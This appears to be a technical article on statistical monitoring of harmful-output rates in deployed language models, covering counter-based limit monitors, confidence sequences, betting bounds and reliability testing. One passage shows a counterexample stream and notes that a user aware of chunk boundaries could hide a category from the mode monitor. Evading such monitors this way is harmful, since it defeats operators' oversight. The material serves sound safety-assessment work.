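| 4 | S S H S | V | S | 0 | 3 | S |
| 5 | H S S V S | S | H | 3 | 1 | S |

In chunk 2 the tie goes to the challenger, so S becomes champion. S loses that position after chunk 3, which contains two Vs, and regains it after chunk 4. Over all 15 events, S occurs eight times, H four times and V three times. A real-time monitor would output S from the seventh event onwards. The four-counter monitor still outputs V for events 7 to 10 and switches to S at event 11.

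### Why the chunks converge

The chunk length has to grow because if every chunk had length 10, chunks in which H happened to outnumber S would keep occurring forever, and the output would never settle. Longer chunks make this rarer, and the proof has to show that it becomes rare fast enough to eventually stop.

By the classical ergodic theorem, the share of time a connected Markov chain spends in each state converges with probability 1 to the reciprocal of that state's average return time. For example, a state that the chain revisits every eight steps on average takes up one eighth of the steps in the long run. The theorem applies to averages that start at the first event, so it covers the running rate but not the rate within a chunk.

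The running rate can tend to 0 while the rate within a chunk returns to 100% infinitely often. This happens if the flagged interactions are exactly those in chunks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By the end of chunk 1,024, there have been 2,047 flags in 524,800 interactions, a running rate of 0.39%. Each new chunk is a smaller share of all interactions so far, so even a fully flagged chunk eventually has little effect on the running rate.

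Ferrère and colleagues prove that Markov chains almost never produce streams like this. If a finite connected chain generates the events and the nth chunk has length n, each event's share of the nth chunk converges with probability 1 to its long-run frequency as n grows. This holds wherever the chunks start, even if they overlap or leave gaps.

The proof breaks each chunk into excursions, which are the stretches between successive visits to a chosen state. A Markov chain starts afresh whenever it returns to a state, so the excursion lengths are independent and have the same distribution. After the mean is subtracted from each length, the average of n lengths has an expected fourth power of at most 3M/n², where M is the expected fourth power of a single length minus the mean. The sum of 3M/n² over all n is finite, so with probability 1 the sum of the actual fourth powers is finite too, and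 its terms must tend to 0. Squares would not work here, because the expected squares shrink only like 1/n and their sum is infinite. The average excursion length within a chunk therefore converges to the average return time. The wait before the first visit in each chunk becomes negligible as the chunks grow.

This result depends on the Markov assumption. *Moving Averages* (Adams and Rosenblatt, 2023) discusses the larger class of stationary ergodic processes, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time and whose running averages converge to the same constants on almost every run. It cites a result of Akcoglu and del Junco that, for every ergodic process, there is some rule for flagging steps under which the flag rates in chunks of length n starting at step n² fail to converge. The rule may depend on the whole past and future of the process, whereas in a finite Markov chain the event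 depends only on the current state. The paper's general criterion, the Cone Condition, also fails for chunks that start near n²/2, as the mode monitor's do. When the condition fails, a typical rule (in a topological sense) produces chunk rates that come arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100% infinitely often. A monitor that looks at one chunk at a time would not find the long-run rate of such a stream, although two counters would.

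### A stream the mode monitor gets wrong

Suppose one event has a higher long-run frequency than any other. By the theorem about chunks, this event is the most common one in every chunk from some point onwards. If the monitor draws it as challenger after that point, it becomes champion and no later challenger can displace it. The proof then only has to show that the monitor eventually makes this draw.

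Ferrère and colleagues justify this last step by saying that the monitor draws challengers at "irregular positions". Chunk n starts at position n(n − 1)/2 + 1, so the challengers come from positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, 29 and so on. Dividing these numbers by 5 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, repeating in that order forever, so the remainders 0 and 3 never occur.

Suppose the stream repeats the five events H, V, S, F, S, where F stands for fraud. Sexual content makes up 40% of the stream and every other category 20%, but S occurs only at positions that leave remainder 3 or 0 when divided by 5, so the monitor never draws it as a challenger and never outputs it. Working through the chunks by hand gives the champions H, V, F, V and H for chunks 2 to 6, and this pattern repeats forever. A fixed cycle of five states is a finite connected Markov chain in which every transition has probability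 1, so the stream satisfies the theorem's hypotheses and is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

Ferrère and colleagues mention two other policies for choosing the challenger that fix this problem. The monitor can draw it at random from the whole alphabet, as their introduction describes, or go through the alphabet in a fixed rotation. On the five-event stream, S is the most common event in every chunk from the tenth onwards, wherever the chunk starts. With four categories in rotation, the monitor draws S within the next four chunks and outputs it from then on. Both policies need a list of the possible events in advance, which is easy to write for harm categories but harder for user accounts, because new accounts keep appearing.

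Even without the repair, the original policy works on chains that have no fixed period. On such a chain, the state at the start of a late chunk is almost independent of that at the start of the previous chunk, so the monitor draws the most common event infinitely often with probability 1. Real traffic is unlikely to repeat every five events, but automated test prompts can follow a fixed schedule, and a user who knew the chunk boundaries could deliberately keep a category away from them. Ferrère and colleagues note that their scheme has difficulty with systems in which certain events can occur only when the monitor is not counting them.

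### The median

The median monitor also works in growing chunks, but it keeps a single candidate grade and needs no challenger. If at least as many events in the chunk lie below the candidate as at or above it, the monitor moves the candidate down one grade. If at least as many lie above it as at or below it, the monitor moves the candidate up.

Suppose reviewers grade flagged outputs from 1 to 5 for severity, and a chunk of ten has grades 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. If the candidate is 3, six outputs are above it and four are at or below it, so the candidate moves up to 4. In another chunk with the same mix, it would stay at 4. Since the candidate moves through the grades in order, it cannot miss the right one, and the five-event problem does not arise. The monitor as written uses six counters, four for the comparisons and two for the chunks. Testing for upward and downward moves in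 alternate chunks reduces the total to four.

An earlier algorithm uses even less memory. In *Frugal Streaming for Estimating Quantiles*, Ma, Muthukrishnan and Sandler (2014) estimate a median by storing a single number, adding 1 when the next item is larger and subtracting 1 when it is smaller. They wanted to keep a separate median for every internet address or social network user, where even a few dozen numbers per user would take too much memory. They show that when the items are independent draws from one distribution, the estimate very probably comes close to the median within a number of steps proportional to its starting distance from the median.

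This estimate keeps moving after it reaches the median, because nearly every new item raises or lowers it, so it isn't a limit monitor. But it starts to move towards a new median as soon as the distribution changes. It can be badly wrong when the items are not independent. On the stream 1, 2, 3, ..., 8, for example, every item is larger than the current estimate, so the estimate rises to 8 by the end, although the true median is 5 (taking the upper of the two middle values).

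### Formulas about frequencies

Ferrère and colleagues extend the method to a small language of yes/no statements about frequencies. The basic statements are linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients, of the form

α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + α_k f_k > α,

where f_j is the frequency of event j. A *frequency formula* combines such inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

"The flag rate is below 1 in 1,000" is a formula with a single inequality. If f₁ is the share of interactions with a flag and f₀ the share without one, it reads

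f₀ − 999f₁ > 0.

Since f₀ = 1 − f₁, the left side of the inequality f₀ − 999f₁ > 0 equals 1 − 1000f₁, which is positive exactly when f₁ is below 0.001. To test this on a chunk, the monitor adds 1 to a positive counter for every unflagged interaction and 999 to a negative counter for every flagged one, then compares the two totals at the end.

According to the theorem, a monitor with four counters can limit monitor any frequency formula over Markov chains. If the formula contains k inequalities, the monitor reads k chunks of length 1, then k chunks of length 2, and so on, testing one inequality in each chunk. Two counters hold the positive and negative totals, and the other two keep track of the chunks. The internal state stores the results until the monitor has tested all k inequalities and can evaluate the whole formula.

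The theorem needs an exception when a long-run frequency lies exactly on a threshold. Take the formula "more than half of the interactions have a flag" and the alternating stream 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The running rate never exceeds one half, so the formula is false on every finite log and a limit monitor should settle on "false". But every fourth chunk, starting with the third, begins with a 1 and has odd length, so it contains more 1s than 0s. The chunk monitor outputs "true" after each of these chunks and never settles.

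### Memory saved and time lost

For a single flag rate, the four-counter method has no advantage. The exact running rate needs only two counters and uses the whole log, while the chunk method uses only the latest chunk. Suppose that interactions are independent and the true flag rate is 0.05%, half the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. After half a million interactions, the chunks are about 1,000 interactions long. A chunk of exactly 1,000 passes the test only if it contains no flags, and about 39% of such chunks contain at least one, so the chunk monitor still outputs "no" about two times in five. The running rate is almost certain to be below the ceiling by then, since about 250 flags are expected and the ceiling corresponds to 500. Chunks of around 20,000 interactions would bring the chunk monitor's failure rate below 1%, but the first of those begins after 200 million interactions.

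The mode monitor is slow for the same reason. After a million events, it compares the champion with the challenger over only the latest 1,400 or so. With two categories at 51% and 49%, the more common one does not lead in about 23% of chunks of that length. A monitor with exact counters needs about 13,600 events before the more common category leads with 99% probability. The four-counter monitor needs a single chunk that long to reach the same probability, and the first such chunk begins after about 92 million events.

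The problem is worse for formulas with many inequalities, because the stream has to be divided among them. One example in the paper is the requirement that no event be 100 times as frequent as another. With 20 harm categories, this gives 380 inequalities, one for each ordered pair. After a million events, the chunks are only 72 events long. If category b occurs even once in a chunk that short, category a cannot occur 100 times as often, so the test of whether a is less than 100 times as frequent as b only checks whether b occurred.

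Twenty counters would take almost no memory, so the savings matter only when there are very many kinds of event, such as one for each account. Even a billion 8-byte counters take up 8 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hold. With four counters, the wait would be very long. If the most active account produces one in 100,000 flagged outputs, a chunk needs about 100,000 events to include that account once on average, and the first chunk that long begins after about 5 billion flagged outputs. Until then, the champion usually has a count of zero. The challenger always has a count of at least one, because its own event opens the chunk, so nearly every challenger becomes champion. The method suits small devices and streams with a few dominant events much better than a search for one unusual account among millions.

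The convergence theorem gives no estimate of these waiting times. Ferrère and colleagues prove a rate for only one case, the exact mode of a stream of independent events of two kinds. If a has probability p and b has the smaller probability q = 1 − p, then the probability that a is the mode after n events is at least

1 − (4pq)^⌊n/2⌋,

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For p = 0.6, this guarantees 99% after 226 events. For p = 0.51, it takes about 23,000. The bound also holds for the events of a single chunk, but then n is the length of the chunk rather than of the log.

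With three or more kinds of event, they write, the exact expressions seem to become intractable, but a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, still limits the error from each rival separately. If events are independent, the probability that a rival with probability q ties with or overtakes an event with probability p after n steps is at most (1 − (√p − √q)²)^n. All these formulas contain the true probabilities, which an operator does not know, so they indicate only how fast a monitor would converge on a known process. An operator needs an error bar calculated from the log itself, such as a confidence interval.

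### Errors now and errors in the limit

Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2022), in *Abstract Monitors for Quantitative Specifications*, distinguish a monitor's errors on finite logs from its errors in the limit. The *prompt-error* is the largest difference, over all finite logs, between the monitor's output and the statistic. The *limit-error* is the largest difference, over all infinite streams, between the limit of the outputs and the limit of the statistic. Upper or lower limits are used where ordinary limits may not exist. The limit-error never exceeds the prompt-error.

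A monitor of the flag rate that outputs r_n has no limit-error and no prompt-error. If it rounds r_n to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, both errors are at most 0.05 points. A monitor that outputs 0 for the first trillion interactions and r_n afterwards has a limit-error of 0, but its prompt-error is 100 percentage points, because every interaction in the log might be flagged.

Both definitions take the worst case over all streams and involve no probability. Ferrère and colleagues' chunk method, which outputs the flag rate of each completed chunk, therefore has the largest possible limit-error, even though it converges with probability 1 on every finite connected Markov chain. If flags fill only chunks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the upper limit of its outputs is 100%, while the true long-run rate is 0.

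A monitor can sometimes save memory by accepting prompt-error without any limit-error. One of Henzinger and colleagues' examples is a server that must acknowledge requests. The statistic is 1 when no request is pending and λ^n when one has been pending for n steps, with λ between 0 and 1. An exact monitor has to count n, which can grow without bound. A two-state monitor can output 1 when no request is pending and 0 otherwise. Its prompt-error is λ, because it outputs 0 when the statistic is still λ after one step. But its upper limit matches the statistic's on every infinite stream, since both are 1 if the server has no pending requests infinitely often and 0 if a request stays pending forever.

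For other statistics, such as the average response time, they prove that accepting prompt-error saves nothing if the limit-error has to be 0. Requests may stop arriving, and the last average then becomes the long-run value, so the monitor must have the average exactly right at every moment. A flag rate has no last value, because every further interaction counts towards it and the early log eventually stops mattering. Their criterion therefore does not cover the flag rate. *A Monitoring-Oriented Theory and Classification of Quantitative Specifications* (Saraç, 2025) combines this framework with the earlier one for monitoring from above and below.

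More recent work from the same group turns away from long-run averages, because these can hide local failures, such as a server starving one client for a long period. In *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) give each moment its own average, in which the weight of other observations shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from that moment, into the past or future. Memory is again a problem, because a monitor that needs future observations may have to keep a partial sum for every moment still awaiting a verdict, while one that uses only past observations can update a single number. They prove that for every k there is a forward-looking task with a delay of k steps that needs at least k registers.

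### A revocable verdict with a confidence score

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Fischer, 2025) adds a number that indicates how firmly the log supports the current verdict, which the four-counter monitor lacks. The properties are formulas of Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), a notation for statements about infinite runs such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Classical monitors are often useless for such statements. For 43 of the 97 common specifications in one suite, the three-valued monitor outputs a question mark after every log.

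Esparza and Fischer assume that the run comes from an unknown finite Markov chain whose states the monitor can observe. The monitor does not need to know the chain's size, but it does need a lower bound p_min > 0 on the probability of every possible transition. From the log, it builds a graph of the states and transitions seen so far. This graph always has exactly one final component, a set of states that can all reach each other and from which no observed transition leads out. If the observed transitions were the only ones, the run would stay in this component forever and visit each of its states infinitely often, so the property would hold with probability either 0 or 1. The monitor outputs "true" if that probability is 1 and "false" if it is 0. If the latest state is new, it outputs a question mark instead, unless the log has already settled the property for every continuation.

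The verdict would be wrong if the chain had a transition out of the component that had not yet occurred. If the run has left every state in the component at least m times without using such an exit, the confidence score is

(1/(1 − p_min))^m.

The score is a ratio of likelihoods. A score of 100 means the observed log is at least 100 times as probable under the best-fitting chain as under any chain on which the verdict could fail. It does not mean the verdict has a 99% probability of being right.

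For example, suppose a service has three states: warming up (W), producing a flagged output (F) and stable (S). The property is "from some point on, there are no flagged outputs". The run starts W, F, W, F, W and then stays in S for 460 steps. The final component is S alone, so the verdict is "true". The run has left S and returned to it 459 times, so if p_min is 1%, the confidence score is about 101. If the next state is F, the graph gains a transition from S to F, which joins all three states into one component. That component contains F, so the verdict changes to "false". The run has left F only twice before, so the score falls to 1.02.

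Esparza and Fischer prove that with probability 1 the verdict is eventually right and stays right, while the score grows without bound. The score requires the lower bound p_min. If exits could have arbitrarily small probabilities, then for any log, some chain with a rare exit would fit almost as well as the best-fitting chain, and the score could never exceed 1.

In a small experiment, Esparza and Fischer used the score to decide when to stop observing each run of a test system. The task was to estimate the share of runs that satisfied the property, which was about 58%, from up to 100 runs with a limited total number of steps. When the final component for successful runs was small, stopping each run at a score of 100 gave accurate estimates sooner than stopping every run after the same number of steps. When the component was large, the method lost this advantage because the score rose slowly,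 as every state in the component had to recur many times.

The same conditions limit the method's use on a deployed language model. An operator cannot observe the full state of the traffic, which includes what users intend to type next, and has no obvious way to choose p_min. LTL also cannot keep an unbounded count, so it can express "flags eventually stop" but not "fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions are flagged".

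## Confidence bounds when interactions are independent

A monitor can attach an error bar to the running rate r_n if each interaction receives a flag with the same unknown probability p, regardless of earlier interactions. By the strong law of large numbers, r_n then converges to p with probability 1, so p is the long-run rate. Streams that would make any irrevocable verdict wrong are still possible, but those whose running rate doesn't converge to p have total probability 0. The operator can calculate the remaining risk, which is that the log is unrepresentative by chance.

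The independence assumption is most realistic when someone sends a model the same prompt repeatedly. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) studies this case. The model draws each reply at random from the same distribution, so the replies are independent and the failure rate for that prompt is fixed. Ordinary traffic fits this assumption less well, so its bounds need corrections, for example for the mixing time (how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its past).

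### Bounds from a log of fixed length

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or more, the probability that the first n interactions contain no flags is at most 0.999^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A monitor that certifies "below 1 in 1,000" if and only if the first 2,995 interactions are unflagged therefore has at most a 5% probability of wrongly certifying a model.

The 95% confidence level describes how often this procedure errs, not the probability that a particular certified model is below the ceiling. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

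For n clean interactions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Bounding the rate below 1 in a million therefore takes about three million clean interactions. A log with flags must be longer. To put the rate below 1 in 1,000, it must contain 4,742 interactions if one is flagged and 6,294 if two are, provided the operator chose the log's length in advance.

A more general interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

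r_n ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The Hoeffding interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5% and a half-width of 0.001, it needs about 1.8 million interactions, roughly 600 times as many as the clean log contains. This is mainly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation, which occurs when half of all interactions are flagged. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the standard deviation of a single flag is about 16 times smaller. The clean log is also the most favourable outcome possible, whereas the width of the Hoeffding interval doesn't depend on how many interactions are flagged.

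### Pointwise and uniform soundness

Both calculations assume that someone looks at the log once, at a time fixed in advance. A monitor outputs a new interval after every interaction, and Henzinger and colleagues, in their work on monitoring fairness, define two standards for such a sequence of intervals I_1, I_2, and so on. If r is the true long-run value, the monitor is

- *pointwise sound* if, for every t, P(r is in I_t) ≥ 1 − δ;
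- *uniformly sound* if P(r is in I_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that the definitions of pointwise and uniform soundness differ in whether "for every t" is outside or inside the probability statement. Uniform soundness implies pointwise soundness, because if all the intervals are correct then each one is, but the converse is false.

Henzinger and colleagues show this with a fair coin that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so the long-run average is 0. After t flips, a monitor outputs the average so far, plus or minus √((2/t) ln(2/δ)). This monitor is pointwise sound by Hoeffding's inequality. With δ = 5%, its interval contains 0 as long as the total score is within about 2.72√t of 0.

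The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability 1, the total's distance from its expected value comes close to √(2t ln ln t) infinitely often. The factor ln ln t grows extremely slowly but without limit, so it eventually exceeds the constant ln(2/δ) in the monitor's formula. An interval that has at least a 95% chance of being right at any fixed moment is therefore almost surely wrong at infinitely many moments.

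In this proof, ln ln t overtakes the constant only after e^40 flips, or about 2 × 10^17, but errors accumulate much sooner. Suppose the ceiling and the model's true rate are both exactly 1 in 1,000, so a certificate of "below 1 in 1,000" would be wrong. An operator recalculates the 95% bound after every interaction and certifies the model as soon as the bound falls below the ceiling. The operator can first certify at interaction 2,995 if there have been no flags, then at 4,742 if there has been at most one, and at 6,294 if there have been at most two.

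| Interactions so far | Chance that the operator has wrongly certified the model |
|---|---|
| 2,995 | 5.0% |
| 4,742 | 7.6% |
| 6,294 | 9.4% |

The chance keeps rising towards 100%. An operator who restarts the count after every flag and waits for 2,995 clean interactions in a row does even worse, because a model with twice the permitted rate passes this test after about 200,000 interactions on average.

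Companies make the same mistake in online experiments. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes firms that compare two versions of a website and watch the results continuously, using statistics designed for a fixed number of visitors. The paper also proves that uniform soundness is equivalent to being correct with probability at least 1 − δ at whatever time the observer stops, even if the observer uses the data to choose that time. A monitor needs this property if anyone will act on its output when the output looks good.

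### Confidence sequences

Statisticians call a uniformly sound sequence of intervals a confidence sequence. The simplest construction divides the permitted error δ among all the moments at which an interval could be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues allot 6δ/(π²t²) to moment t, and these shares add up to δ. Putting the share into Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of

√(ln(π²t²/(3δ)) / (2t))

for independent flags.

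This wastes some of the permitted error, because the running rate after a million interactions is nearly the same as the running rate after a million and one. Howard and colleagues instead divide time into epochs that each last twice as long as the one before. They find a straight line that the accumulated deviation is unlikely to cross within each epoch, give each epoch a share of the error, and fit a smooth curve over the lines. The number of epochs grows only like the logarithm of t, so the price of covering all of them grows like ln ln t. For flags, their formula becomes

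r_t ± 0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t).

The paper's constant is 1.7 for observations that vary as much as a coin scoring +1 or −1. Flags are either 0 or 1, which are half as far apart, so the constant for flags is 0.85.

The table gives half-widths in percentage points for δ = 5%.

| Interactions | Hoeffding, one fixed moment | A share of error for every moment | Howard and colleagues |
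|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 3.36 | 2.11 |
| 1 million | 0.136 | 0.399 | 0.217 |
| 100 million | 0.0136 | 0.0453 | 0.0222 |

Uniform soundness makes the interval about 60% wider here. Howard and colleagues recommend the closed formula only when simplicity is vital, because numerical methods give tighter bounds. One such method keeps the interval less than twice as wide as the textbook fixed-time interval over five orders of magnitude in time.

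No such bound can be tightest at every time, so an operator has to choose when precision matters most. The bound is only modestly looser at other times. With one standard boundary at 95% confidence, the running total may deviate by up to 3.0 standard deviations at the time the operator tuned the boundary for, and by up to 3.6 after a hundred times as long.

For rare flags, these intervals are much too wide, because they too allow for a rate of 50%. Howard and colleagues also give a 95% confidence sequence that adapts to the observed variation:

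r_t ± [1.7 √(V(ln ln(2V) + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln(2V) + 13] / t.

V is the sum of squared differences between each flag and the running rate just before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller. When flags are rare, V is close to the number of flags. With 100 flags in a million interactions, the interval runs from about 42 to 158 per million, a half-width of about 58. The previous formula gives a half-width of 2,170 per million for the same log.

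If the monitor flags nothing in t interactions, the upper bound on the rate is about 14.9/t, so it takes about 14,900 clean interactions to bound the rate below 1 in 1,000. That is about five times the 2,995 needed when the operator fixes the number of interactions in advance, but much of the difference arises because the formula is general.

### Bounds from betting

In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct tighter confidence sequences by treating each candidate value of the rate as a claim to bet against. If the candidate is correct, nobody can expect to profit, so a large profit is evidence that the candidate is wrong.

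1. For every candidate rate m between 0 and 1, open an account with one unit of money.
2. Before each interaction, choose a bet λ for that account, using only the earlier flags. A positive λ is a bet that the next interaction will have a flag, and a negative λ is a bet that it won't. The bet must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m, so that the account can never go below zero.
3. When the flag x arrives, multiply the account by 1 + λ(x − m).
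4. Exclude m once its account reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence. The candidates that remain form the confidence set.

If m is the true rate, x − m averages zero, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the bet. By Ville's inequality, an account that starts at 1 and never goes negative in such a fair game has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 1/δ would average more than 1 unit, which is impossible in a fair game. The true rate therefore stays in the confidence set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

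An excluded candidate can stay excluded even if its account later shrinks. A monitor can therefore issue an irrevocable certificate, which is impossible without assumptions about the stream, but the certificate has a probability of up to δ of being wrong.

To test the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the monitor bets against flags in the account for m = 0.001. If it stakes everything each time, every clean interaction multiplies the account by 1/0.999, and the account reaches 20 at interaction 2,995. The fixed-time calculation gives the same number, but here the guarantee holds at all times. However, a single flag empties the account permanently.

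Staking half the account each time is safer than staking all of it. The account then takes 5,987 clean interactions to reach 20, and a flag halves it, which takes about 1,385 clean interactions to win back. The monitor can also divide the initial unit equally between staking everything and staking half. The account then reaches 20 after about 3,530 clean interactions. If a flag wipes out the half that stakes everything, the monitor can continue with what remains of the other half. Howard and colleagues' numerical bounds use the same idea but spread the money over many bet sizes.

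Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead adjust each bet to the mean and variance observed so far. One version has a closed-form formula that, in their experience, is more than 500 times faster to compute than a comparable method by Howard and colleagues. In their simulations, the direct betting method gives narrower intervals than either of these.

Their theorem requires only that the expected value of each observation, given the past, stays the same. For flags, this is no weaker than independence, because the probability of a 1 determines a flag's entire distribution. For severity scores between 0 and 1, it is weaker, because the spread of the scores can change as long as their mean stays the same.

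*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) applies the method to benchmark tests, where each question costs money and the evaluator wants to stop as soon as the accuracy estimate is precise enough. The paper uses records of earlier models to predict which questions would be most informative. On some of its synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than these adaptive rules.

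### When to stop and certify

A monitor using a confidence sequence certifies the model when the upper bound drops below θ, rejects it when the lower bound rises above θ, and otherwise continues. Mohandas classifies individual prompts in the same way, as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and the system answers only those it has certified as feasible.

The error guarantee requires uniformly sound bounds, but the radius Mohandas gives is slightly too narrow. It grows at exactly the rate in the law of the iterated logarithm, without the extra margin needed to contain the fluctuations. On a stream with a 50% failure rate, the bound would almost surely fail at some point.

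How long certification takes depends on the gap between the true rate p and the ceiling θ. In the betting procedure, the best fixed strategy is to stake a fraction 1 − p/θ of the account against each flag. The logarithm of the account then grows on average by

D = p ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ))

per interaction, and the account reaches 1/δ after roughly ln(1/δ)/D interactions. Excluding θ also excludes every higher rate, since the same strategy earns at least as much against those. For a ceiling of 100 flags per 100,000 interactions and 95% confidence, the waiting times are as follows.

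| True flags per 100,000 interactions | Approximate interactions before certification |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 4,500 |
| 50 | 19,500 |
| 90 | 580,000 |
| 99 | 60 million |

When the true rate p is close to the ceiling θ, the waiting time is about 2θ ln(1/δ)/(θ − p)², so if the gap between them is ten times smaller, the wait is a hundred times longer. No rule with the same error guarantee can be faster on average. An operator who does not know p in advance will need somewhat longer. If the true rate is θ or higher, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying the model.

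For example, Williams and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 was flagged for unsafe assistance with self-harm 3.7 times per 100,000 turns. If that were the exact rate and the flags were independent, certifying a ceiling of 5 per 100,000 would take about 1.6 million turns, and certifying a ceiling of 4 per 100,000 would take about 26 million. The choice of ceiling can therefore matter more than the choice of statistical method.

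### Predicting a finite future

A bound on the long-run rate does not rule out flags in the next interactions. A certificate of "below 1 in 1,000" would be correct for a model with a true rate of 0.09%, but that model will still produce about 900 flags in its next million interactions. For harms so serious that even one matters, the operator needs the probability of no flags over a given future period.

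That probability depends on a prior, meaning a distribution that describes which values of p seemed plausible before the log began. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the probability of n clean interactions is the average of (1 − p)^n over all p, or 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m clean interactions is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that m more will be clean after n have been:

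(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 2,995 clean interactions, there is a 50% chance that the next 2,996 will also be clean, but only a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Raising the chance for the next million to 95% requires about 19 million clean interactions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the continuous-time version of this rule for software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of another t failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the software has an even chance of running another t₀ hours without failing. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To reach even a median time to failure of a billion hours, this observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure.

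Prior belief can replace some of this testing. In the simplest version of their model, it counts as b additional hours of failure-free operation, so after t₀ hours of testing without failure, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. If the requirement is a median of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, b has to be 999,000, which means the assessor would have to believe nearly the whole claim before the test started.

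A developer's record of past successes adds little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. With a uniform prior, the probability that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes.

### Testing for very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion from classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They assumed that a program fails with the same probability on every input, as in the coin model. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of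 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the problem, because common faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs, one after another, from a small program cut its failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 removals to meet the aviation requirement, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

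Littlewood and Strigini describe a real command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while its estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires a new failure-free period. By the same reasoning, a failure-free log from before a language model is updated is not direct evidence about the updated model.

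Language models receive far more traffic than flight software. If interactions are independent, bounding the rate of harmful outputs below one in a billion takes about three billion interactions without a harmful output. ChatGPT's traffic would supply these in little more than a day. But this test runs on real users, so any harm it reveals has already happened.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper from two decades earlier. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence was increasingly limited by whether the test oracle, which decides if an output is correct, could be trusted. For a deployed model, the oracle is the classifier that assigns the flags. They also corrected readers who had cited them for a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, beyond which testing could prove nothing.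 They had proposed no such number, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence an assessor can collect about it.

### Conservative priors and staged deployment

The calculations above depend heavily on the prior, which assessors can rarely justify in full. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini and others developed for safety-critical software, requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 70% confident that this system never fails". The method considers all the priors that fit this belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer (*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, 2018). Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst cases of this kind for the probability that a system will operate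 without failure in the future, using the same coin model.

For a belief of strength q that the flag rate is exactly zero, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single positive rate. This rate is low enough to have plausibly produced no flags so far, but high enough to threaten the next period. After n clean interactions, where n is large, the guaranteed probabilities of a further clean period are:

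| Prior belief that the rate is zero | Next n interactions clean | Next n/10 interactions clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 48% | at least 90% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 97% |
| 70% | at least 91% | at least 98.7% |

The guarantee depends on the length of the next period relative to the log, which suggests expanding a deployment in stages. A system serves a few users first, and each stage without failures supports a somewhat larger one. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that they link each stage to a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without failure over a finite future period, which limits the risk while there is still little evidence.

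*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider this practice inevitable for self-driving cars, because any claim that such a car is safe enough has a non-negligible chance of being wrong. The earliest stage is still the weakest because it relies almost entirely on prior belief.

The confidence bound depends heavily on the belief that the rate might be exactly zero. That belief is reasonable for some very simple systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults. The belief is much harder to defend for a language model that samples its words at random, because most harmful texts have some small probability of appearing.

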